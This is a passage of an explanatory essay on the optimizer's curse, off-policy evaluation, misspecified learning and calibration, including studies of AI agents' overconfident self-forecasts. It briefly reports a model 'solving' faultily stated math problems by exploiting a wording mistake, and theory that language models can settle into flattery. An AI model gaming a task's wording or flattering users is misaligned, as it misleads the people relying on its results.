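Bastani and her co-authors think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough to fit a model that looks accurate but too little for weighting to show that the model is wrong. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes reducing the scatter by choosing a rule that stays closer to the old procedure and so avoids very large weights.

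Weighting also works only under certain conditions. The old procedure must have had a non-zero chance of taking every action that the new rule would take. If the lottery had never sent anyone without English to the town, weighting couldn't show how such people would do there. The analyst must know the old procedure's probabilities or estimate them well, which is difficult if caseworkers placed people according to something they didn't record, such as ambition. One person's placement must not affect another's outcome, as it might if the new rule sent so many cooks to one town that they competed for the same jobs. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the estimate is unbiased only if the rule doesn't depend on the cases used to score it. A rule chosen using those cases is again subject to the optimizer's curse.

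### What a model can still add

Doubly robust estimation combines a model with weighting. The analyst starts with the model's prediction for every case under the new rule, then uses the matching cases to correct it:

estimated value = (1/N) × [sum of mᵢ over all cases + sum of (Yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ over the matching cases]

Here mᵢ is the model's prediction for case i under the new rule. If the probabilities are right, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. If the model is right, the correction averages zero even when the probabilities are wrong.

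*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that when the outcome model and the weighting probabilities are both wrong, the bias of the combined estimate depends on the product of the two errors. Suppose the model overestimates every outcome by 0.2, and the true probability of choosing each action is 1.1 times the analyst's figure. If the true value is 0.55, the bias is 0.2 with the model alone, 0.055 with weighting alone, and −0.02 with the two combined.

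The model does less to reduce the noise. In the lottery example, even a perfect model would lower the standard deviation for ten cases only from 34 to 27 percentage points. That model would remove the luck in who happens to match, but whether the person in case 10 finds a job would still count five times.

Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public data sets in which the result of every possible action was known. They hid all but one result per case, estimated the value of a rule from the remaining results, and compared the estimate with the rule's true value. Estimates from the model alone had a large bias, while weighted and doubly robust estimates had none. The doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighted ones.

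### The refugee estimates revisited

Bastani and her co-authors sent their criticism to the 2018 team before publishing it, and the team responded with new estimates. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied weighting and doubly robust estimation to real placements by a large American resettlement agency, which they consider close to random. Their form of weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, so the estimated employment rate can't exceed 100%. In the data from the 2018 paper, 33.7% of refugees actually found work. The estimates of what the algorithm would have added are:

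| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, as in 2018 | 13.2 | not given |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, weights from observed match rates | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The model's estimate of the gain lies within the range of the other estimates. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results, but the intervals are too wide to settle that. The interval for weighting includes both zero and twice the model's estimate.

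They repeated the exercise with newer data, other prediction models and other ways of placing people, for ten set-ups in all. Every estimate of the gain was positive, although six of the 30 confidence intervals extended below zero. In one set-up with newer data, the weighting estimate was 1.6 points and the model's was 7.8. In several others, the model's estimate was the lowest. The set-ups share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate studies would be. A real gain looks likely, but its size is uncertain.

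The team also suggests that its models might not have overestimated the gain, because its methods pull predictions towards the average and so may understate the differences between locations that the algorithm relies on. In the ridge example, by contrast, the penalty created a false difference between two towns. Regularisation can therefore bias the estimated gain in either direction, depending on what it shrinks.

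### Options the agent never tries

Weighting requires past choices that sometimes departed from the plug-in rule. An agent that always follows that rule chooses its favourite option with probability 1 and every other option with probability 0, so it can't apply weighting to its own records.

An agent that learns only from its own choices tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates. Suppose a planner chooses between an old hall and a new one for a monthly concert. She correctly estimates the old hall's worth at 60. The new hall is worth 70, but after one bad evening there she estimates it at 50. She books the old hall every time and loses 10 points per concert. Because she never books the new hall, she never sees the mistake in her records. If she had overrated the new hall instead, she would have booked it and found out.

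Economists call beliefs self-confirming when they are correct about everything that happens as people act on them, though they can be wrong about situations that never arise. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define this for games, where each player makes the best response to his beliefs about the others. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, find that the same kind of false belief underlies the Lucas critique, a warning in macroeconomics that relationships observed under one government policy may break down under another.

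An agent can get stuck even if its model is correctly specified. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give a simple case in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Each option pays either 1 or 0, and the agent tries each one once, then always picks the one with the higher average payoff. If the better option pays 0 on its trial and the worse one pays 1, the agent never goes back to the better one, because the worse one's average can fall but never reaches 0.

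More generally, they show that the danger comes from a "decoy", their term for a false description of the world that agrees with the truth about some inferior option and makes that option look best. For the planner, the decoy is "old hall 60, new hall 50". If there is no decoy, the agent's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. A decoy gives the agent some chance, perhaps a very small one, of choosing the inferior option forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The planner would be safe if she knew that the two halls' values added up to 130, because once she learned that the old hall was worth 60, she could work out that the new one was worth 70.

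### What exploration costs and buys

The obvious remedy is to book the new hall sometimes even though its estimate is lower. Suppose the planner thinks it has a 20% chance of being worth 70 and an 80% chance of being worth 50. Its expected utility is 54, so the plug-in rule never selects it. But suppose she has 100 concerts left, and holding the next ten in the new hall would show her which value is correct. If the new hall is worth 50, she loses 100 points during the trial. If it is worth 70, she gains 10 points at every one of the 100 concerts, or 1,000. On average, the trial gains her 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 100 = 120 points. If she had only ten concerts left, she would lose 60 points on average from the same trial.

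She could instead draw lots before each concert, giving the new hall a 10% chance, and write down the probability. If the new hall is worth 50, she loses an average of 1 point per concert. Her records will then contain the non-zero probabilities that weighting needs, so she can use them to score other booking rules later. She can also change the probabilities as she learns. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that doubly robust estimates remain unbiased in that case, as long as each probability and prediction depends only on earlier results.

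Slivkins and colleagues point out that when a service explores, the current user takes the risk while most of the benefit goes to later users, and that an online platform can't force anyone to try a new product. Sometimes circumstances provide variety without deliberate exploration. For example, if the old hall closes for repairs, the planner has to use the new one. Slivkins and colleagues find that an agent that never experiments on purpose can still do well if its cases vary enough and outcomes depend on them in a simple way, such as linearly.

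### Learning when every candidate model is wrong

Exploration supplies data about neglected options, but the agent still has to interpret that data with the models it has. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of a Bayesian's models is true, the beliefs narrow to a limited set of models as data accumulate but may keep shifting within that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the beliefs concentrate near the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to the model's probability for it, then average over outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities.

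Suppose it rains on 40% of evenings, but the concert planner considers only two possible rates, 20% and 70%. The divergence is

for 20%: 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.105

for 70%: 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.192

The 20% model is closer to the truth by 0.087 per evening. If she starts with equal odds, then after 100 evenings she will typically favour it by about e^8.7, or 6,000 to one. She becomes almost certain of a false rate and keeps booking the open air. She will never correct this by updating her beliefs, but she can detect it from her average shortfall of 20 points.

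The weather doesn't depend on where she holds the concert. In many problems, though, an agent's choices determine what it observes, so the model that fits best depends on what the agent does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for this situation. The agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and it believes only in the models that best fit the data those actions produce. For a single agent that gets no advance information, they measure how badly a model θ fits by

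K(θ) = sum over actions x of (share of the time the agent takes x) × (divergence of θ from the truth about x)

An action the agent never takes has a share of zero and drops out of the sum, so only the model family, not the data, limits what the agent can believe about it. If the family contains the true model, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

Their example is a seller who can charge 2 or 10. On average, she would sell 34 units at the low price, for a revenue of 68, and 2 units at the high price, for a revenue of 20. She assumes sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a between 33 and 40 and of b between 3 and 3.5. The correct values are 42 and 4. If she always charges 2, the best-fitting model has a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts a revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so she raises the price. If she always charges 10, every best-fitting model predicts a higher revenue at 2, so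 she lowers it. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other. The best-fitting model then has a = 40 and b = 10/3, and it predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price.

Her average shortfall over all sales is zero, because this estimate equals her average revenue, (35 × 68 + 20) / 36 = 66.7. She would find the error only if she looked at each price separately. At a price of 2 her revenue averages 1.3 more than the estimate, and at a price of 10 it averages 46.7 less.

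Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. In their theory, a system that can't distinguish users' approval from accuracy may settle into flattery or swing back and forth, depending on how its developers reward it.

Random experimentation doesn't solve the problem. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study an agent that uses Thompson sampling. Before each decision, it picks one of its models at random, with a probability equal to its current belief in that model, and acts as if the model were true. They work out the case of two actions and two wrong models that recommend different actions. If one model fits better whatever the agent does, the agent settles on that model. If each model fits better than the other when the agent follows it, the agent settles on one of them, and chance can decide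 which. If each model fits worse than the other when the agent follows it, as with the seller's prices, the agent switches between them forever. Whenever the agent keeps switching, or settles on a model that recommends the worse action, its regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions. More data won't help, because the agent needs a model it isn't considering.

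## How large are the gaps in practice?

Organisations have compared forecasts with results for decades, and the results usually fall short. The records rarely show why, because they mostly cover options that someone chose. The optimizer's curse, a selection effect, would make those options fall short of their forecasts even if nobody was biased, while optimism would also inflate the forecasts for rejected options. Forecasters can also report more than they privately expect when a high figure wins funding. Studies of AI agents can often rule out the selection effect, because the researchers assign the tasks and collect a forecast for every one.

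### Development projects and infrastructure

For many of its projects, the World Bank calculates an economic rate of return, which is the yearly return to the whole economy on the money invested. It does this at appraisal, before approving the loan, and again at completion. *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice* (Pohl and Mihaljek, 1992) compares the two figures for 1,015 projects. The average was 22% at appraisal and 16% at completion. The completion figure is still partly a forecast, because a new dam or road has most of its working life ahead of it.

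Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose the true returns of all proposals average 10%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, and the appraisals are unbiased but have errors with the same standard deviation. If the Bank accepts every proposal with an appraised return above 10%, the accepted projects will have an average appraisal of 22% and an average true return of 16%. But this example assumes that the Bank rejects half of the proposals it appraises, and we can't check that from the returns on completed projects.

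Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, found that 258 large transport projects cost an average of 28% more than estimated. The overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), by the same researchers, reports that passenger numbers on 27 rail projects averaged 51% below the forecast, while traffic on 183 road projects averaged 9.5% above it.

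Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) extended the comparison to 2,062 public projects in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*. On average, railways cost about 40% more than estimated and delivered about a third less benefit. Roads cost about 24% more and delivered about 4% less. If those averages applied to a railway expected to return $2 in benefits for every dollar spent, it would return about 94 cents, so it should not have been built. A road with the same estimate would return about $1.55.

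Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued in 2002 that the best explanation for cost overruns was that people who wanted the projects approved deliberately understated the costs. Overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, though they should have if forecasters were making honest mistakes and learning from them. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) replied in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that selection produces the same pattern even if the original forecasts are unbiased, whenever the forecasts influence which projects go ahead. Learning wouldn't remove that gap between forecasts and outcomes unless forecasters became more precise or began to shrink their estimates toward the average.

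Selection cannot fully explain the gaps, though, because it should make traffic fall short of the forecast on roads as well as railways, and road traffic exceeded the forecast. A fairer test of bias would use forecasts for every project under consideration, made by people with no stake in the decision. The state engineers' estimates for the Californian highway contracts came close to this, and they were about right on average.

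### Launched experiments and grants

Online companies test a new feature by showing it to a random group of users, and usually launch it only if the measured benefit is clearly above zero. Optimism has less effect on these estimates because they are measurements, but launching only the features that test well strongly favors overestimates. Suppose a feature's true benefit equals one standard error of the test, and the company launches it only if the measured benefit exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In the tests that lead to a launch, the measured benefit averages about 2.5 standard errors, so a second measurement after launch should average about 60% lower.

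Lee and Shen (2018), at Airbnb, showed in *Winner's Curse* that adding up the measured effects of launched features overstates their combined effect, and they derived a correction. A company can also check the total directly by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for several months. The original selection doesn't bias this second measurement, as long as the company doesn't use it to pick winners again.

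Grant-makers mostly forecast whether a grantee will reach some milestone, because the value of a grant is much harder to measure. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published *How accurate are our predictions?*, a review of 743 forecasts its staff had made about grants. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), was 0.217. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts were only modestly informative. A foundation's milestone forecasts can show no large gap from outcomes even if it overestimates how much good its grants do.

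### AI agents that take paid work

The simplest utility scale for an AI agent that either succeeds or fails at a task counts success as 1 and failure as 0. On this scale, the agent's expected-utility estimate is its forecast chance of success, and its average shortfall is its average forecast minus its success rate.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models contracts to write short Python programs. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for an incorrect one. The model first stated its chance of success, p, and then accepted or declined. By that estimate, the contract's expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, or 60 cents if p is 80%.

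The researchers drew half the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and half from 193 that all of them failed. They adjusted the tasks for two models released later, so that these models could also solve half of their contracts. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and could see its earlier successes and failures.

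Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also stayed overconfident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the offers. Its profits rose, although it had not become any better at predicting which tasks it could solve.

Selection can't explain these gaps, because the models gave forecasts for the contracts they declined as well as those they accepted. The artificial mixture of tasks doesn't explain them either, because every model again overestimated its success rate in a separate test on 1,140 tasks from the same collection. The models in these two experiments included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with their reasoning switched off so that they couldn't solve the task while working out the forecast. In a third experiment, on 499 longer software repairs, models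 that reasoned were no better at forecasting than those that didn't.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally, given forecasts that were too high. For each level of profit w that a model had already accumulated, they looked for a threshold t such that the model accepted contracts with forecasts above t and declined the rest. The thresholds correctly predicted most decisions. A model whose forecast is exactly t should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function u must satisfy

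t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

which rearranges to

t × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − t) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If t is 0.7, each extra dollar is worth only 3/7 as much as the one before, which is strong risk aversion. The researchers found some risk aversion in every model. They also checked that utility always rose with profit, but the second equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the evidence of rationality is that the models used consistent thresholds.

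A high threshold could also come from a model that maximizes average profit but adjusts for the possibility that its forecasts are too high. Such a model might accept a bet only at a forecast of 70% or more, even though the bet is worth taking at any probability above 50%. Its choices would look the same as those of a risk-averse model that doesn't adjust its forecasts.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

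*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent forecasts better once it has seen some of its own work. The study used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software repairs. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies, which could read the code but not run the tests, estimated the chance of success at different stages.

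| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reviewing the finished repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a review that looked for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The paper's most quoted comparison, an estimated success rate of 77% against an actual rate of 22%, comes from Gemini's review of finished repairs. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt were even further off. All three models became less confident as they watched the work progress, and Claude's forecasts fell below its success rate. But confidence fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting which would fail.

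The tasks were a random sample and the agents attempted all of them, so the models could not favour tasks that looked easy. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's repairs higher than Gemini's, and both were overconfident in every case, so favouring their own work doesn't fully explain the overconfidence.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. Sometimes the reviewer found a real bug. In one repair to a library catalogue, a reviewer without this instruction saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the new field from the output and gave it 25%, and the repair did fail.

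With GPT as the reviewer, though, the request mostly lowered forecasts whether or not the repair had worked, by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 on successful ones. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 and 8 points, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, which suggests that those reviewers did find some real faults. With only 100 tasks, neither Claude's difference nor Gemini's is statistically significant.

If a reviewer is overconfident by a similar amount on every task, simply rescaling its forecasts can also narrow the gap. Kaddour and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that converts GPT's stated probabilities into observed success rates. The average gap between forecast and success rate, measured within groups of similar forecasts, fell from 42 points to 1, compared with 30 for the bug search. They don't describe testing the curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it, so the 1-point figure may understate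 the gap on new tasks.

Rescaling also can't show which repairs are good. Giving every GPT repair a 35% chance of being good would score 0.23 on the Brier measure, much better than the 0.40 of GPT's ordinary reviewers. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested rescaling on programs not used in the fitting. Rescaling cut the Brier score sharply, but the forecasts were barely better than giving every program the average pass rate. An operator could use such forecasts to predict how many programs will fail, but not to decide which ones to check.

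### A model that picks its own problems

In August 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies shapes with differential equations. The model had to choose problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's forecasts with its results.

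The researchers removed eight problems that already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, and five whose statements were faulty. The model had "solved" two of those five by exploiting a mistake in the wording. In one, it set a parameter to zero, which made the equation true of everything. Counting that as a success would have confused the measured utility with what the researchers wanted.

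For the remaining 87 problems, the average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, a rate of 0.103. The gap of 51 percentage points is wider than GPT's or Claude's on the software repairs, but selection probably accounts for part of it. The model presumably considered many problems and kept the promising ones, including some that looked promising only because its forecast was too high.

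Suppose a model considers 600 open problems and has a 10% chance of resolving each. It forecasts 60% for 100 of them, chosen at random, and 0% for the rest, so its average forecast is exactly right. If it lists only the problems with a forecast of at least 50%, it will list those 100, with an average forecast of 60%, and resolve about ten. This result is close to the real one, although the model doesn't overestimate its ability across all 600 problems.

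Its forecasts are still badly calibrated, since it resolves only 10% of the problems it rates at 60%. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts above 50% were much too high for problems of this kind, but not whether the model would overestimate its chances on problems someone else had chosen. To find out, researchers could ask the model for a forecast on every problem in a list compiled by mathematicians, then have it attempt them all, including those it rates at 5%.

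The forecasts may still have been useful for ranking the problems. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But several problems were closely related, and when Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this in a similar set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the same measure was 41% to 91%. The model may also have put more effort into problems it gave higher forecasts, which would make its ranking look better than it was.

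### An agent that underestimates itself

Agents' estimates can be too high or too low. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of how well agents manage their time, reports preliminary experiments in which agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then guessed what percentage of hidden tests their version would pass. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. Of the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still consistently overestimated, sometimes guessing in the mid-90s when its program passed fewer than half the tests, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points.

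Opus 5 may have underestimated its scores largely because they were so high. It passed 96.8% of the tests, so it could not have overestimated its average by more than 3.2 points. An agent with the same scores that always predicted 86% would have underestimated its average by about 11 points without assessing its work. When Opus 5 did fail, its prediction was no better than the other agent's. On one very large program, both agents predicted about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

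Agents can also overestimate how long a task will take while overestimating their chance of success. In the main study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its time on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%. Sol typically predicted about three times its actual running time. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. An agent that declines a 20-minute task because it expects the task to take an hour gives up value that won't appear in any record of its shortfalls.

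### Later models and other kinds of task

More capable models often have smaller gaps, but the relationship isn't simple. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models 189 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, and asked each model to forecast its chance of success before each task. They ran every task 32 times, which removes most of the luck from the comparison. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The gaps were 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B, a small model, and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B, the model Tmax-9B was developed from. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

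More information may improve an agent's estimates more than extra reasoning does. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) asked agents to predict their own scores while varying how much they knew about the task and how much they reasoned. The agents were overconfident on average. Giving them more information reduced the gap between predicted and actual scores, while more reasoning had almost no effect.

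An agent that proposes its own improvements is also subject to selection, because it tries the changes it expects to work best. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an agent design programs that find patterns in DNA. The agent had to write down a numerical prediction before testing each change and explain any difference from the result afterwards. Comparing predictions with results did not lead to better programs. The full procedure did worse than asking the same model for many independent programs and keeping the best, despite using seven to eight times as much computation.

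## When can a decision-maker trust its own forecast of how well it will do?

An agent can rely on its forecasts if they are calibrated and it follows the plug-in rule, basing its choice only on the forecast. Its choices then turn out, on average, as well as it predicted, and it could not have done better by responding to the same forecasts differently. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call these guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*.

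### Proof of the two guarantees

Take an event that either happens or doesn't, such as rain, and let p be the forecast chance that it happens.

1. Collect all the days with the same forecast p. The agent chooses the same option on each of them, because its choice depends only on the forecast.
2. Since the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on a fraction p of those days. The chosen option's average realised utility is therefore p × U(option if rain) + (1 − p) × U(option if dry), which is its estimate.
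3. If the agent had taken another option on those days, its average utility would have equalled that option's estimate, for the same reason. That estimate is no higher, because the plug-in rule picked the highest.
4. This is true for every value of p, so it is true over all the days together.

The optimizer's curse doesn't arise here, because the forecast determines the choice and the error averages zero for each forecast. But the proof assumes that the utilities are the same every day. If getting wet is worse for the agent on days when the forecast is too low, step 2 fails.

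*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) proves the reverse, that forecasts are calibrated if no agent, whatever its options and utilities, can gain by responding to them differently. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a 5% forecast. An agent that trusts the forecast, and should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, will go without one on all of those days. It would do better on average by carrying one.

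### An umbrella and two forecasters

Gopalan and Hu give an example of such an agent. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gets 100 if it carries an umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day. It loses 10 points if it carries the umbrella on a dry day and 90 if it is caught in the rain without it.

Suppose half of all mornings are bright and half are overcast, and it rains on 20% of the bright days and 60% of the overcast ones. One forecaster gives those figures as the chance of rain, while another gives 5% on bright mornings and 60% on overcast ones.

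| Forecaster | Morning | Forecast | Choice | Estimate | Average realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Bright | 20% | Carry | 92 | 92 |
| Calibrated | Overcast | 60% | Carry | 96 | 96 |
| Miscalibrated | Bright | 5% | Leave | 95.5 | 82 |
| Miscalibrated | Overcast | 60% | Carry | 96 | 96 |

With the calibrated forecaster, the agent expects an average of 94 and gets 94. With the other, it expects 95.75 and gets 89, so both guarantees fail. Its average shortfall is 6.75 points, and it would have got 5 points more if it had learned to carry an umbrella when it heard "5%".

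One guarantee can also fail without the other. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who says 40% when the chance of rain is really 20%, and 60% when it is really 80%. Their agent gets 1 point for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise, so it carries one whenever the forecast is at least 50%. It expects to be right 60% of the time but is right 80% of the time. Correcting the forecasts would raise its estimate to 80% without changing any of its choices.

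### The cost of miscalibration

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which is the absolute difference between each forecast and how often the event happened when that forecast was made, averaged over all occasions. In Hu and Wu's example it is 0.2, although the agent loses nothing.

Hu and Wu therefore proposed measuring what the miscalibration costs. For a given decision, they compare the agent's average utility under the plug-in rule with what it would have got if someone had first corrected the forecasts. The calibration decision loss is the largest such difference over all possible decisions with utilities between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Hu and Wu relate the two measures as follows:

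(expected calibration error)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × expected calibration error

If a forecast is off by d, no option's estimate can be off by more than d, since utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent may overestimate its chosen option by d and underestimate the best one by d, so it loses at most 2d. On other utility scales, the limit is 2d times the stake. The miscalibrated umbrella forecaster has an expected calibration error of 0.075 and the stake is 90 points, so the loss could have been as much as 13.5 points, though it was actually 5.

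Two forecasters with the same calibration error can cause very different decision losses. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for guessing correctly whether an event will happen, and bets against the event when the forecast is exactly 50%. If the first forecaster always says 50% and the true chance is always 55%, the agent is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, so it loses an average of 10 points per bet. The second forecaster's predictions are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 percentage points too high. Only forecasts between 50% and 55% then lead to the wrong bet, and these bets lose little because the true chance is between 45% and 50%. The average loss over all forecasts is about a quarter of a point.

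A small decision loss doesn't mean the agent's estimates are accurate, though. If the second forecaster's client receives 100 points whenever the event happens and has no choice to make, it loses nothing through bad choices but expects 5 points too many every time. Expected calibration error does limit this kind of mistake, because the average shortfall cannot exceed that error multiplied by the stake. For the umbrella, the limit is 0.075 × 90 = 6.75 points, which equals the shortfall in the example.

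### Why a finite record may not be enough

Neither measure can be estimated reliably from a finite record if forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, explain why using the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. No two forecasts are exactly the same, so in hindsight there is always a way of reading them that gets every day right. For example, if it rained after a forecast of 41.27% and was sunny after one of 41.28%, the agent should have treated the first as certain rain and the second as certain sunshine. If the agent is scored by squared error, the decision loss measured on the record is at least 1/9 however long the record is, even though the true loss is zero.

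A terrible forecaster could have produced the same record. It could always rain after a forecast of 41.27% and never after one of 41.28%, with every other value just as decisive and the right share of rainy values in each range. These forecasts would be as badly miscalibrated as they could be, but nobody could tell until some value came up twice. That typically takes more than 1,000 days if there are a million equally likely values, and it never happens if there are infinitely many.

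The usual remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 40–50%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. But the measured error can depend on the choice of bins. Gopalan and Hu consider a forecaster who puts the chance of rain just under 50% on every dry day and just over 50% on every rainy day. With ten equal bins, the dry and rainy days fall into different bins and the measured error is nearly 0.5. With eleven, they share the middle bin and the measured error is zero.

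### Measures that can be audited

One solution is to exclude absurd readings of the forecasts. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. They consider only readings in which a higher forecast never counts as a lower chance of rain. Their cutoff calibration error limits how much the agent could gain from such readings. To calculate it, one takes a range of forecasts, adds up outcome minus forecast for the days in that range, and divides by the total number of days. The cutoff error is the largest result for any range, ignoring the sign.

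Rossellini and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of outcomes. The formula requires about 200,000 outcomes to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error below 0.05. In simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues, the estimates were much steadier than this guarantee suggests, with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.02 for 1,000 outcomes.

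Gopalan, Stavropoulos and their co-authors work out which sets of readings an auditor can check. If the agent acts when its corrected forecast is above some threshold, the answer depends on the set's VC dimension, which is the largest number of forecasts for which the readings can produce every possible pattern of acting and not acting. If readings must keep the forecasts in order, the dimension is 1, because the agent never carries an umbrella at a 30% chance of rain but not at 60%. The auditor can also check readings under which the agent switches between acting and not acting a limited number of times as the forecast rises.

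Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite record is enough, even if a reading must change only gradually so that similar forecasts mean similar things. Such a reading can still move very slightly above and below the threshold to produce any pattern of actions, so the dimension is infinite.

Bairaktari and colleagues instead allow every way of swapping one action for another, even absurd ones, but have the agent round its forecasts at random before acting. With a grid of quarters, a forecast of 37% becomes 25% with probability 0.52 and 50% with probability 0.48, which keeps the average at 37%. Because rounded forecasts repeat, past records can show how often the event follows each one. The resulting measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, can be estimated at nearly the 1/√n rate. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the regret of an agent that rounds this way is at most four times the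 measure.

This approach is better at detecting forecasts that are in the wrong order. When Bairaktari and colleagues reversed their simulated forecasts, so that high values meant low chances, the cutoff error no longer tracked the agent's regret, but the new measure still did. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure intended to be checkable from a sample and to limit decision-makers' losses.

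### Asking only for what the decision needs

Calibration becomes much harder to check when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a model predicts which of ten skin diseases a patient has, giving each disease a probability in multiples of 10%. There are 92,378 possible forecasts. To check full calibration, a doctor would need enough patients to see how often each disease occurred under each forecast the model gives. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, note that the data needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

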